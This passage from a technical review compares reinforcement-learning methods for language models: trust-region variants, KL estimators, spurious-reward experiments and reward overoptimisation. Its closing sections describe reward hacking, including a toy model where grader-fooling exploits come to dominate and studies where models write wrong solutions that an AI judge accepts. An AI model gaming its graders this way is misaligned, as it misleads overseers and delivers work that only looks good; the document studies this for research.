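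Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent a collapse. Starting from the unconstrained method, they blocked a token's contribution only if its advantage was negative and its probability had fallen by at least 0.5 from the rollout policy's value. This stabilised training, although at most 0.5% of the updates met the condition. Blocking only falls of 0.8 or more did not prevent the collapse, and neither did blocking falls of 0.5 or more measured from recomputed probabilities. They suggest that penalising a token to which the model gives a high probability may damage what it learned in pretraining. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment shows only that these updates do harm.

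The result does not show that DPPO is better than ordinary clipping. A fall of 0.5 at least halves a token's probability, so the ratio is at most 0.5. PPO's lower limit of 0.8 would therefore also have blocked all of these updates if the program had measured ratios from the inference software's probabilities. The experiment is good evidence for restraining such steps and for measuring them from those probabilities. The case for limiting probability shifts instead of ratios rests more on learning speed.

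### Larger runs and a comparison by a rival group

Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO and CISPO in five larger settings, four with 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models and one with an 8-billion-parameter model. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached better final scores in all five. CISPO failed completely on the 30-billion-parameter base model, and GRPO collapsed on a version already trained for reasoning. On the base model, DPPO without routing replay did better than the other methods did with routing replay.

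These results come from DPPO's developers. Cai and colleagues, who propose a different method, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with many algorithms, using eight updates per batch and no reference penalty. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics and four coding benchmarks.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 8.2% | 28.3% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 52.4% |
| CISPO | 30.5% | 51.3% |
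| DAPO | 34.6% | 54.3% |
| GSPO | 35.1% | 53.7% |
| DPPO | 39.0% | 53.8% |
| Their best version | 41.5% | 59.7% |

DPPO's advantage over GRPO is large in mathematics but only 1.4 points in coding, where DAPO scored slightly higher than DPPO. In this test, GRPO and DAPO both used a lower limit of 0.8 on the ratio, but GRPO's upper limit was 1.2 and DAPO's was about 1.25. If this small difference really changes the mathematics score by 7 points, a gap of a few points between any two methods may reflect the choice of threshold more than the kind of constraint.

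### Correcting a token instead of ignoring it

DPPO's mask drops a token's gradient once the token has moved too far, but doesn't bring the token back. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, make this criticism, although they share several authors with the DPPO paper. (The first author is Jiarui Yao, not the Feng Yao who measured the training-inference mismatch.) Their method, DRPO, replaces the mask with a smooth penalty. If an update would move a token further from the rollout policy, DRPO multiplies its gradient by

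$$1-\frac{|\pi(y_t\mid s_t)-\mu(y_t\mid s_t)|}{\delta}$$

With $\delta=0.2$, a token that has moved by 0.1 gets half its usual gradient, and one that has moved by 0.2 gets none. At 0.3, the gradient reverses and pushes the token back. If the update points back towards the rollout policy, the minus sign becomes a plus, which makes the correction stronger.

DRPO matched or outperformed the best competing method in six settings. In the two that used 8-bit precision, ratio-based methods such as GRPO often collapsed early. DPPO was stable on the 30-billion-parameter model but often learned more slowly than DRPO.

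A variant that applied the correction only outside DPPO's limit did about as well as full DRPO, so Yao and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the correction. This is hard to assess because they give the threshold as 12.5, and a probability cannot change by more than 1. If 12.5 is the $\delta$ in the formula, the multiplier stayed between 0.92 and 1.08 and no gradient reversed. If it is the penalty coefficient $1/(2\delta)$, then $\delta$ was 0.04 and their explanation can hold.

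The same experiments also tested the surrogate objective without a trust region. In some settings it did very well, and adding clipping or a mask made the results worse. In three of the six settings, however, its performance dropped during training. The largest drop was on a 4-billion-parameter model, whose accuracy on the AIME contests fell from 0.25 to 0.17. Ordinary KL and total variation penalties scored lower than DRPO, although they resemble the penalties in the improvement theorems more closely than DRPO's penalty does.

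A third paper with some of the same authors questions how DPPO decides which updates move the policy outwards. DPPO looks only at whether the sampled token's ratio is moving away from 1, but raising one token's probability lowers others, so the divergence over the whole distribution can shrink while that ratio grows. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, derive a formula that predicts whether a small step will raise or lower the KL divergence. For a positive advantage and a sampled token $k$, the change has the sign of

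$$(\pi_k-\mu_k)+\sum_i\pi_i(\mu_i-\pi_i)$$

DPPO's rule uses only the first term. The sum accounts for the rest of the vocabulary.

They checked both rules against what happened after a real update, using 61 batches of 1,024 responses. An average batch had 1,435 tokens outside the limit, and the rules disagreed on about 82 of them. After the update, 36.9% of the disputed tokens that DPPO's rule let through had moved further out, compared with 34.2% of those that the new rule let through. The new rule was still wrong about a third of the time on these tokens. Each prediction covers only one token's own gradient, while the real update combines the gradients of every token in the batch. Training with the new rule nevertheless gave better scores than DPPO in all four settings.

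### Projecting distributions and limiting each prompt

*TROLL* (Becker, Freymuth and colleagues, 2025) enforces a KL limit at every token of a sampled response. When the new distribution is too far from the old one, the method replaces it with the closest distribution inside the limit, which is a weighted geometric average of the two. For example, if the old policy gave "yes" a probability of 50%, the new one gives it 90%, and the limit is 0.13 nats, the method lowers the new probability to about 75%. Unlike clipping, it lets some gradient through for tokens that reach the limit. To save memory, it keeps only the most probable tokens, since five to ten usually cover more than 99.99% of the probability.

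Compared with clipping, TROLL raised success rates by roughly 3 to 10 percentage points in mathematics and 7 to 18 in coding. It also stably trained some models on which clipping failed entirely. This is some of the best evidence that a more faithful trust region helps in practice. But the KL limit applies to the projected distributions, which exist only in the training calculation. The model itself can still move arbitrarily far, so Becker and colleagues add a penalty that pulls its output towards the projection. Users get the model without the projection, so the limit is not guaranteed to hold for the model they use.

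QUATRO, introduced by Lee, Lyou and colleagues (2026), in *QUATRO*, limits the KL divergence between whole-response distributions, separately for each prompt. The best policy within that limit has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda_x}$$

This target resembles the ideal policy under a reference penalty, but it uses the previous policy instead of a fixed reference, and each prompt has its own coefficient $\lambda_x$. Training moves the model towards the target. If a response has become more likely than it is under the target, the gradient lowers its probability.

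The ideal target is guaranteed to have at least as high an expected reward on a given prompt as the old policy, because it is the best policy within the limit and the old policy is also within the limit. This argument needs no surrogate or large constants. The guarantee doesn't carry over to the trained model, which may not reach the target or stay within the limit, because the program estimates $\lambda_x$ from eight responses and takes only a few gradient steps towards the target. Even if the model stayed within the tightest limit in the experiments, 0.001 nats, a one-in-a-million output could become about 230 times as common in a single iteration.

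Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model and measured the share of problems it solved at least once in a given number of attempts, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Method | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.7% | 64.4% |
| GSPO | 32.2% | 60.9% |
| QUATRO, limit 0.1 | 32.6% | 63.7% |
| QUATRO, limit 0.01 | 31.0% | 65.8% |
| QUATRO, limit 0.001 | 29.7% | 68.7% |

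A tighter limit made the model less accurate on a single attempt but kept more of its different ways of reaching an answer. Which setting is better depends on how many attempts a user can make. Reusing each batch for more updates or raising the learning rate made GSPO's training unstable, but QUATRO stayed stable under both changes. Removing the term that pulls responses back towards the target made the reward collapse and the KL divergence spike.

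### A long run without a trust region

The main evidence against needing a trust region comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training recipes, and fitted the reward $R_C$ after an amount of computation $C$ to the curve

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting reward, $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, and $B$ and $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ describe how quickly it gets there. The reward is the pass rate on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from training. CISPO and GSPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO's clipping, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training.

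Their final recipe therefore used CISPO, which has no trust region, and omitted the reference penalty. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way for 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps. Training stayed stable, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half. Training a large mixture-of-experts model was also stable over about 7,100 steps. However, training with CISPO collapsed in two of the tests by Qi and colleagues, and CISPO scored lower than DAPO in the comparison by Cai and colleagues.

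Numerical precision is the most likely explanation for the collapses. Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer in 32-bit precision in both the training and the inference software, and this change alone raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Qi and colleagues ran their stability test in BF16 to provoke failures. The VeXact experiments also support this explanation, since an unconstrained policy gradient collapsed with ordinary inference software but kept improving when the training and inference software agreed exactly. Neither stale samples nor a mixture-of-experts architecture seems sufficient to explain the difference. In the long training run, the training software could get up to eight steps ahead of the inference software, which is similar to the eight updates per batch in the larger DPPO runs, and one of the models that stayed stable was a mixture-of-experts model. But nobody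 has run the scaling recipe in all four combinations, with and without the 32-bit layer and with and without a trust region, so this explanation remains an inference.

Tuning could account for CISPO's lower score in the comparison by Cai and colleagues. They ran CISPO with its default settings, while Khatri and colleagues built a training recipe around it. That recipe also averages the loss differently, filters out problems on which every response gets the same score, and stops very long responses. Any of these changes could affect how tightly updates need to be constrained.

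Khatri and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both found that ordinary ratio clipping holds back learning, but they disagree about whether anything should replace it. A developer who can make the training and inference software agree closely may manage without a mask, at least on problems with checkable answers. Where the mismatch is large, as with 8-bit inference, leaving out the trust region is risky, and DPPO and DRPO have the better record.

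### Stability without step-by-step improvement

These experiments support the claim that a well-chosen step constraint can prevent collapses and speed up learning on the measured reward. They do not show that each update improves the model. Qi and colleagues tested their larger models every five or ten steps, and Khatri and colleagues every hundred, so a rising curve can include many updates that lowered the expected reward. Zhou and colleagues found that every method they tested with DPPO's KL limit did worse when they tightened the limit from 0.15 to 0.05. If the theorems explained the success of these methods, one might expect a tighter limit to be safer, though even 0.05 is far too loose for any useful bound.

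Nearly all of the scores come from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The DPPO paper also includes a few tests with a learned reward model. In one of them, DPPO raised the reward of a 4-billion-parameter model to 51.3 at step 150, compared with 36.7 for GRPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an outside benchmark of open-ended requests, the DPPO model from that step won 80.9% of comparisons after a correction for length, and the GRPO model won 77.1%. Training remained stable under DPPO's constraint, and the reward reached 70.3 by step 450, but later versions of the model scored lower on AlpacaEval than the one from step 150. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit flaws in the reward model.

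## Language-model experiments that change implementation details

By Engstrom and colleagues' measures, a handful of code-level details changed scores on simulated robots roughly two to four times as much as the choice between PPO and TRPO did. Language-model developers have to settle similar implementation details, including how to rescale rewards, how to average over responses of different lengths, and how to estimate the distance from the reference policy. The improvement theorems do not cover most of these choices.

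### Rebuilding an early PPO recipe

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt an early OpenAI system that trained models to summarise Reddit posts, and listed 25 details of the program. Some of these details directly affect the step constraint. For example, dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so two calculations of the same token's probability give different results. This would make importance ratios differ from 1 before any update, so they turned dropout off. Other details concern the token that marks the end of a text. If the program also uses this token as padding, supervised training ignores it and the model does not learn to stop.

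With these details in place, summaries from their best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones in nearly 80% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5. But the only detail they tested removing was reward whitening, which divides the rewards in a minibatch by their standard deviation. Whitening made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate, though summaries of equal length did about equally well with or without it. The results therefore show that the full set of details works, but not which of the other 24 were necessary.

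Two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model ended about 50 and 85 nats from their starting model, although every run used a penalty coefficient of 0.05. Both earned a higher reward after the penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces.

### Normalisation, averaging and clip range

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several details separately. They worked mainly at Alibaba and are not the ByteDance group that studied the training-inference mismatch. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, starting from both pretrained and post-trained versions. All runs used PPO's clipped objective without a value network or a reference penalty. They report most results as training curves, and their published configuration lists one random seed,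 so small differences deserve little weight.

Many programs divide the advantage by its standard deviation, and one test removed this division. If 99% of the responses in a batch are right, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so dividing by it gives each wrong response an advantage of about −10, compared with −1 when half are right. Removing the division made training more stable and raised accuracy on easy problems, where nearly all the model's answers soon became correct, but made little difference on hard problems. A larger advantage produces a larger gradient, so this detail can affect how far an update moves the policy even when the clipping interval stays the same.

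GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which the responses nearly agree. In a group of eight responses, a wrong one gets an advantage of −2.6 if it is the only wrong one and −1 if four are wrong. Liu and colleagues had better results when they subtracted the group's average reward and divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. That divisor is the same for every question, so it changes the size of the update but not the relative weight of the questions.

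The method of averaging over tokens also affects what the model learns. GRPO averages within each response before it averages over responses. Each token in a correct 100-token answer therefore has ten times the weight of a token in a correct 1,000-token answer, which favours short correct answers. Long wrong answers get a weaker penalty per token than short ones, so training discourages them less. DAPO instead gives every token in the batch equal weight. This worked better for the pretrained models, especially on hard problems, but GRPO's method worked better in most tests on the models that had already been post-trained.

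The effect of the clip range also depended on the starting model. Raising the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 had little effect on the variety of output from the pretrained models, where clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens, and sometimes lowered their accuracy. In the models with earlier post-training, the higher limit slowed the loss of variety and improved accuracy. At 1.2, clipping mostly affected words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", which often introduce a new step of reasoning. At 1.28, it mostly affected commas and common words such as "the". The 4-billion-parameter model did best at 1.32, the highest limit tested, and the 8-billion-parameter model at 1.28. The paper suggests a "scaling law" for the smaller model, but a few settings between 1.2 and 1.32 are too little evidence for one.

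Training programs must also handle responses that reach the length limit before they finish. Leaving these responses out of the update helped when the limit was about 8,000 tokens but hardly at all at 20,000. At the longer limit, many of the unfinished responses were repetitive text that would never have ended, so penalising the model for them did little harm.

Finally, they combined the group average, the batch-wide standard deviation and equal weight for every token in a method called Lite PPO. It outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on the pretrained models. On the smaller model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then collapsed, while Lite PPO kept improving. All three methods use PPO-style clipping, so clipping alone does not explain the difference in stability.

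### Three ways to estimate a KL divergence

The reference penalty requires an estimate of the KL divergence from the new policy $\pi$ to the reference policy. An exact calculation would have to cover every possible response, so programs use the sampled tokens instead. For each sampled token, let $w=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)/\pi(y_t\mid s_t)$. The three common estimators are

$$k_1=-\log w,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log w)^2,\qquad k_3=w-1-\log w$$

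The average of $k_1$ over tokens drawn from $\pi$ is the KL divergence by definition, although single values can be negative. $k_3$ adds $w-1$ to $k_1$, and this term averages zero, so $k_3$ has the same average as $k_1$. $k_3$ is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. The average of $k_2$ is close to the KL divergence only when the policies are similar.

A training program can use a KL estimate in two places. It can subtract the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did with $k_1$, or it can add the estimate to the loss, which it differentiates and minimises, as GRPO does with $k_3$.

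If a model's vocabulary is only "yes" and "no", and training has raised the probability of "yes" from 50% to 80%, the KL divergence from the reference is 0.193 nats. Its slope is 1.39, so it grows by about 0.0139 if "yes" gains another percentage point. A correct penalty should therefore pull "yes" back with a strength of 1.39. The table gives each estimator's values and the average pull it produces. A negative pull moves "yes" further from its reference probability of 50%.

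| Estimator | If "yes" is sampled | If "no" is sampled | Average | Pull when in the loss | Pull when in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 | 1.39 |
| $k_2$ | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 1.39 | −0.31 |
| $k_3$ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 1.88 | −0.49 |

An unbiased estimate can have the wrong gradient because the average depends on the policy in two ways. The policy determines the value of the estimate for each token, and it also determines how often each token appears. The full gradient has a term for each:

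$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]+\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi]$$

When the estimate is in the loss, the software treats the sampled tokens as fixed and so computes only the first term. It computes only the second term when the estimate is in the reward.

For $k_1$ the first term is zero. The reference probability is a constant, so it disappears when the software differentiates $k_1$, and the remaining gradient lowers the probability of whichever token was sampled. These changes cancel on average, so this penalty adds noise but does not hold the model near the reference, however large its coefficient.

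With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty can push the policy further from the reference. In the example, "no" is already rarer than under the reference policy, but it receives a penalty of 0.584 and "yes" only 0.095, so training makes "no" rarer still. With $k_3$ in the loss, the penalty does restrain the model, but its slope of 1.88 is that of the KL divergence from the reference to the new policy. The penalty in GRPO's stated objective is the divergence in the opposite direction, which has a different gradient.

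*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the corresponding result for $k_2$, which has the wrong average but gives the right gradient when used in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses a term that has the value of $k_3$ and the gradient of $k_2$. Both results concern single tokens and assume that the current policy generated the samples. Over a whole response, $k_2$ in the loss omits the effect of an early token on which contexts come later, whereas $k_1$ in the reward includes it.

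### Experiments with the reference penalty

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with $k_1$ and $k_3$ in each position. They used the same form of REINFORCE throughout and tried coefficients from 0.05 to 1.

| Penalty | Result |
|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Stable, with the best final scores |
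| $k_3$ in the loss, as in GRPO | Stable, with lower final scores |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Unstable at some coefficients |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every coefficient |

These results agree well with the gradients. With a coefficient of 0.05, moving from $k_3$ in the loss to $k_1$ in the reward raised Qwen's mathematics scores by a relative 6% on average, and its scores on college physics, chemistry and biology by 19%. Llama instead improved more in mathematics (16%) than in the sciences (4%).

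Some of this difference may come from a stronger pull toward the reference rather than from the wrong gradient. The same coefficient can produce a stronger pull when $k_3$ is in the loss, as in the example, and Shah and colleagues found that stronger penalties lowered scores. Comparing models at equal distance from the reference would separate the two effects.

They also trained models on samples from weights that were several updates old. None of the four versions has the right gradient for these samples, but $k_1$ in the reward and $k_3$ in the loss still stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty. A known correction for single tokens multiplies the estimate by the importance ratio before adding it to the loss. Differentiating the product gives both terms of the full gradient.

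Another problem is that $k_3$ contains $w$ itself, which can be enormous. If a token's probability has fallen from 0.1 under the reference to 0.0001, then $w$ is 1,000 and $k_3$ is 992, while $k_2$ is only 24. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that rare, extreme values of $k_3$ derailed the training of a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Training stayed stable with $k_2$. The paper's method estimates the probability of a whole response, so its errors in $\log w$ are larger than those for single tokens in an ordinary model.

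### What a reported KL figure means

A developer who reports that KL stayed below some value has to specify the estimator. Suppose the new policy raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 99%. The true KL divergence is 0.64 nats, but $k_2$ averages only 0.31. The average of $k_3$ is correct, but about 70% of it comes from the 1% of samples that are "no". In a set of 50 samples, there is a 60% chance that all are "yes", in which case $k_3$ averages 0.19.

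A low KL also does not show that the penalty kept the model close to the reference. A program with $k_1$ in the loss can log an accurate, low KL even though its penalty does not, on average, pull the model back. The KL may be low only because the learning rate was low or the run was short, and a longer run with the same coefficient could move the model much further away. The coin inequality also requires the KL for whole responses to the prompts in question, measured on the policy that users will get.

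### Random rewards that raise test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards of 1 or 0 assigned at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding responses that matched a wrong answer raised it by 24.1. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo models usually showed no gain or got worse.

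Much of the gain came from writing Python code more often. Before training, the model already wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 61% of these answers and in 28% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training.

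Random rewards give every token an average advantage of zero, so without clipping the updates should also average to zero. Shao and colleagues suggested that clipping upsets this balance and strengthens whatever the model already tends to do. An upper limit of 1.2 allows a token with a probability of 0.5 to gain 0.1, but a token with a probability of 0.001 can gain only 0.0002. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* quotes DAPO's developers on the same asymmetry, which was their reason for raising the upper limit.

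To test the idea, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways, including making only one update per batch. None of these runs improved reliably over 650 steps, and their results varied greatly with the random seed. They left the exact mechanism to future work, but in the abstract of their February 2026 revision they present the clipping bias as the explanation.

### The dispute over clipping

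Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment with the same main settings and reached a different conclusion. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and models often improved without it and sometimes got worse with it. A Llama model previously trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping. Its gradients exploded around step 150. The result is good evidence that clipping is not necessary for a gain.

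They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is weaker because it is based on average sizes and does not account for direction. With random rewards, the unclipped part averages zero, so even a much smaller bias from clipping could matter over hundreds of updates if it always pointed the same way.

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how often random rewards mislabel right and wrong answers. They show that the signal lost to mislabeling is smaller and less variable for a model that is usually right, which may explain why strong models train more smoothly. But in their formula the average loss equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided, so the formula does not explain why accuracy should rise.

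Oertell, Zhan and colleagues offer some evidence of a bias in the algorithm. Under random rewards, two simpler methods left performance flat, while PPO and GRPO sometimes raised it and sometimes lowered it considerably. On a small problem with no language model, GRPO drifted towards the choices that were initially more likely, but plain REINFORCE did not.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen's pretraining data contained MATH-500 problems, so training on random rewards may bring out memorised answers. On new arithmetic problems that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Chen and colleagues reject contamination as the explanation because the distilled Llama model also improved. But they report signs of MATH-500 contamination in both its base model and its teacher, so this result does not settle the question.

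*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the supposed memorisation to particular layers of the network. It counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of the conclusion. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the starting scores in several such papers were too low because of how the models were tested. Shao and colleagues had themselves found that irrelevant placeholder text in the prompt could raise Qwen's initial score. *Mirage or Method?* reports that surprising results of this kind depend on whether the pretrained model can already solve the task when given several attempts.

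Chance may also contribute. Random updates cancel on average, but each one still changes the model, and when a single change of habit raises accuracy by 15 points, some runs will make that change by chance. This would fit the large differences between seeds, though it does not explain why accuracy rises more often than it falls. Of these explanations, the existing habit has the most direct support, since prompting alone reproduces much of the gain, but the role of clipping is still unresolved.

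### Whether a higher score shows that the mechanism worked

When rewards are random, every policy has an expected reward of 0.5, so no update can raise it and there is no gain for an improvement theorem to guarantee. Yet the test score rose by more than 20 points. A higher test score is therefore not evidence that the surrogate objective predicted a real gain in reward, or that the step constraint kept the prediction accurate.

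The 7.7-point gap between random and correct rewards does not isolate the reward's contribution either, because the two runs changed the model in different ways. With correct rewards, the model used code more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in words. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that future studies include runs with meaningless rewards as a control.

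### Details compared with algorithms

The following results give a rough idea of how much an implementation detail can matter compared with a change of algorithm. They come from different models and tests, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable.

| Change | Kind of change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $k_3$ moved from the loss to the reward | Detail | Stable training becomes partial or complete collapse |
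| $k_3$ in the loss replaced by $k_1$ in the reward | Detail | Scores 4% to 19% higher in relative terms |
| Last layer computed in 32-bit precision, in the scaling study by Khatri and colleagues | Detail | Estimated ceiling on the pass rate rises from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| GRPO replaced by DPPO, in the comparison by Cai and colleagues | Algorithm | 11.3 points higher in mathematics, 1.4 in coding |
| One algorithm replaced by another in FP16, in the tests by Qi and colleagues | Algorithm | Almost no difference |

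So a detail can matter as much as the choice of algorithm, and a badly placed penalty can ruin a training run. But we can't use these results to calculate a ratio like the one from the robot experiments. Engstrom and colleagues could calculate theirs because they trained both algorithms with and without the same set of details, which none of the language-model studies compared here does.

The distinction between a method and its implementation details is also less clear for language models. TRPO and PPO limit policy changes in different ways, but GRPO and DAPO both use PPO-style clipping and differ mainly in details such as averaging, the upper clip limit and the treatment of overlong responses. Liu and colleagues, who found that Lite PPO beat both, were therefore comparing three sets of details. Separating the effects of the step constraint from those of the details would require training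 methods with different constraints, such as GRPO, DPPO and CISPO, with every combination of normalisation, averaging and numerical precision, and repeating each run with several seeds.

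## Experiments in which measured reward and intended outcome part ways

With random rewards, a model's test score can rise even though no update can raise the expected reward. In other experiments, the measured reward rises throughout training while the outcome the developers want gets worse. This does not contradict the improvement theorems, which apply only to the measured reward.

### A small example

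Suppose 30% of a model's answers are correct, 69% are wrong, and 1% are exploits that fool the grader. Correct answers get a measured reward of 0.6, perhaps because the grader takes off marks for style. Wrong answers get 0, and exploits get full marks of 1. The developers value a correct answer at 1, a wrong one at 0, and an exploit at −1, because an exploit passes for a good answer and does harm.

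Training then multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(λ × measured reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. This produces the ideal policy under a reference penalty with coefficient $\beta=1/\lambda$.

| λ | Correct | Wrong | Exploits | Measured reward | Intended value | KL from the start, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 5 | 73% | 8% | 18% | 0.62 | 0.55 | 1.0 |
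| 10 | 35% | 0.2% | 64% | 0.86 | −0.29 | 2.7 |

The intended value peaks at 0.61 when the KL divergence is about 0.6 nats, and by 1.6 nats it has fallen back to its starting value. Neither point is visible in the measured reward, because its slope with respect to λ is its variance under the current policy, which is never negative. The slope of the intended value is the covariance between the two scores. This is positive at first, because most of the variation is between correct and wrong answers, which both scores rank in the same order. It becomes negative once wrong answers are rare, because most of the variation is then between correct answers and exploits, which the two scores rank in opposite order.

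Smaller steps would not prevent the exploits. Training could go from λ = 0 to λ = 10 in a thousand tiny updates, and every one would raise the measured reward. Each answer is a single action here, so the surrogate objective has no error, and even a perfect trust region would lead to the same result. The reference penalty, however, determines where training stops. With $\beta=0.2$, the optimal policy is the one in the second row. With $\beta=0.04$, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, more than 99% of the optimal policy's answers are exploits.

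### Overoptimising a learned reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall systematically. Human judgements were too expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the intended outcome. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and Gao and colleagues fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to its choices. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, using either PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling. The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under PPO followed

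$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Most of these runs had no reference penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, it raised the smaller reward model's score at a given KL divergence but left the gold score unchanged. The policy stopped earlier on the same gold-score curve, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. They also report that PPO's own step constraint seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though they do not know why. That is a hint that step constraints do more than stabilise training, but they ran no experiment to isolate the effect.

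In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ both to raise the gold score and to lower it. A KL budget that suits one method is therefore a poor guide for the other, and KL figures are unreliable as general safety limits.

The same formula fits methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies it to models trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and uses win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure the outcome. Developers can collect new judgements and refit the reward model between rounds of training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows overoptimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

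Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how large a KL budget the data can support. They treat the intended rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the reward model rests on $M$ comparisons, a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to the prompt, and the policy stays within $K$ nats of the original, then the expected gain in intended reward is at most

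$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Moving the policy more than roughly $\log(pM)$ nats does not raise this ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises the ceiling so slowly that, with $p=1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds only 37%. Tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and newer reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters closely matched the predicted dependence on $M$. These tests selected or reweighted stored answers and did not train a policy, so they describe an ideal optimiser. The formula also limits only how much a policy can gain. The same proof with the sign reversed limits a loss to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is 1.4 standard deviations at 1 nat, and the value of $K$ does not show whether the policy is gaining or losing.

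### Judges, rubrics and automatic checks

In more recent training, a language model judge often provides the reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They knew the right answers but used them only to measure accuracy. The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

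The remedy was to have the same model also play a critic, who argues to the judge that the solution is wrong. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the right answers, and held up for much longer. However, the critic also made new exploits possible. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct, because the judge favoured length.

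A rubric gives the judge a list of specific criteria, and the reward is the weighted share of them that an answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rubric rewards on medical and scientific questions. Three stronger models then checked the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. On HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a more accurate training judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score kept improving.

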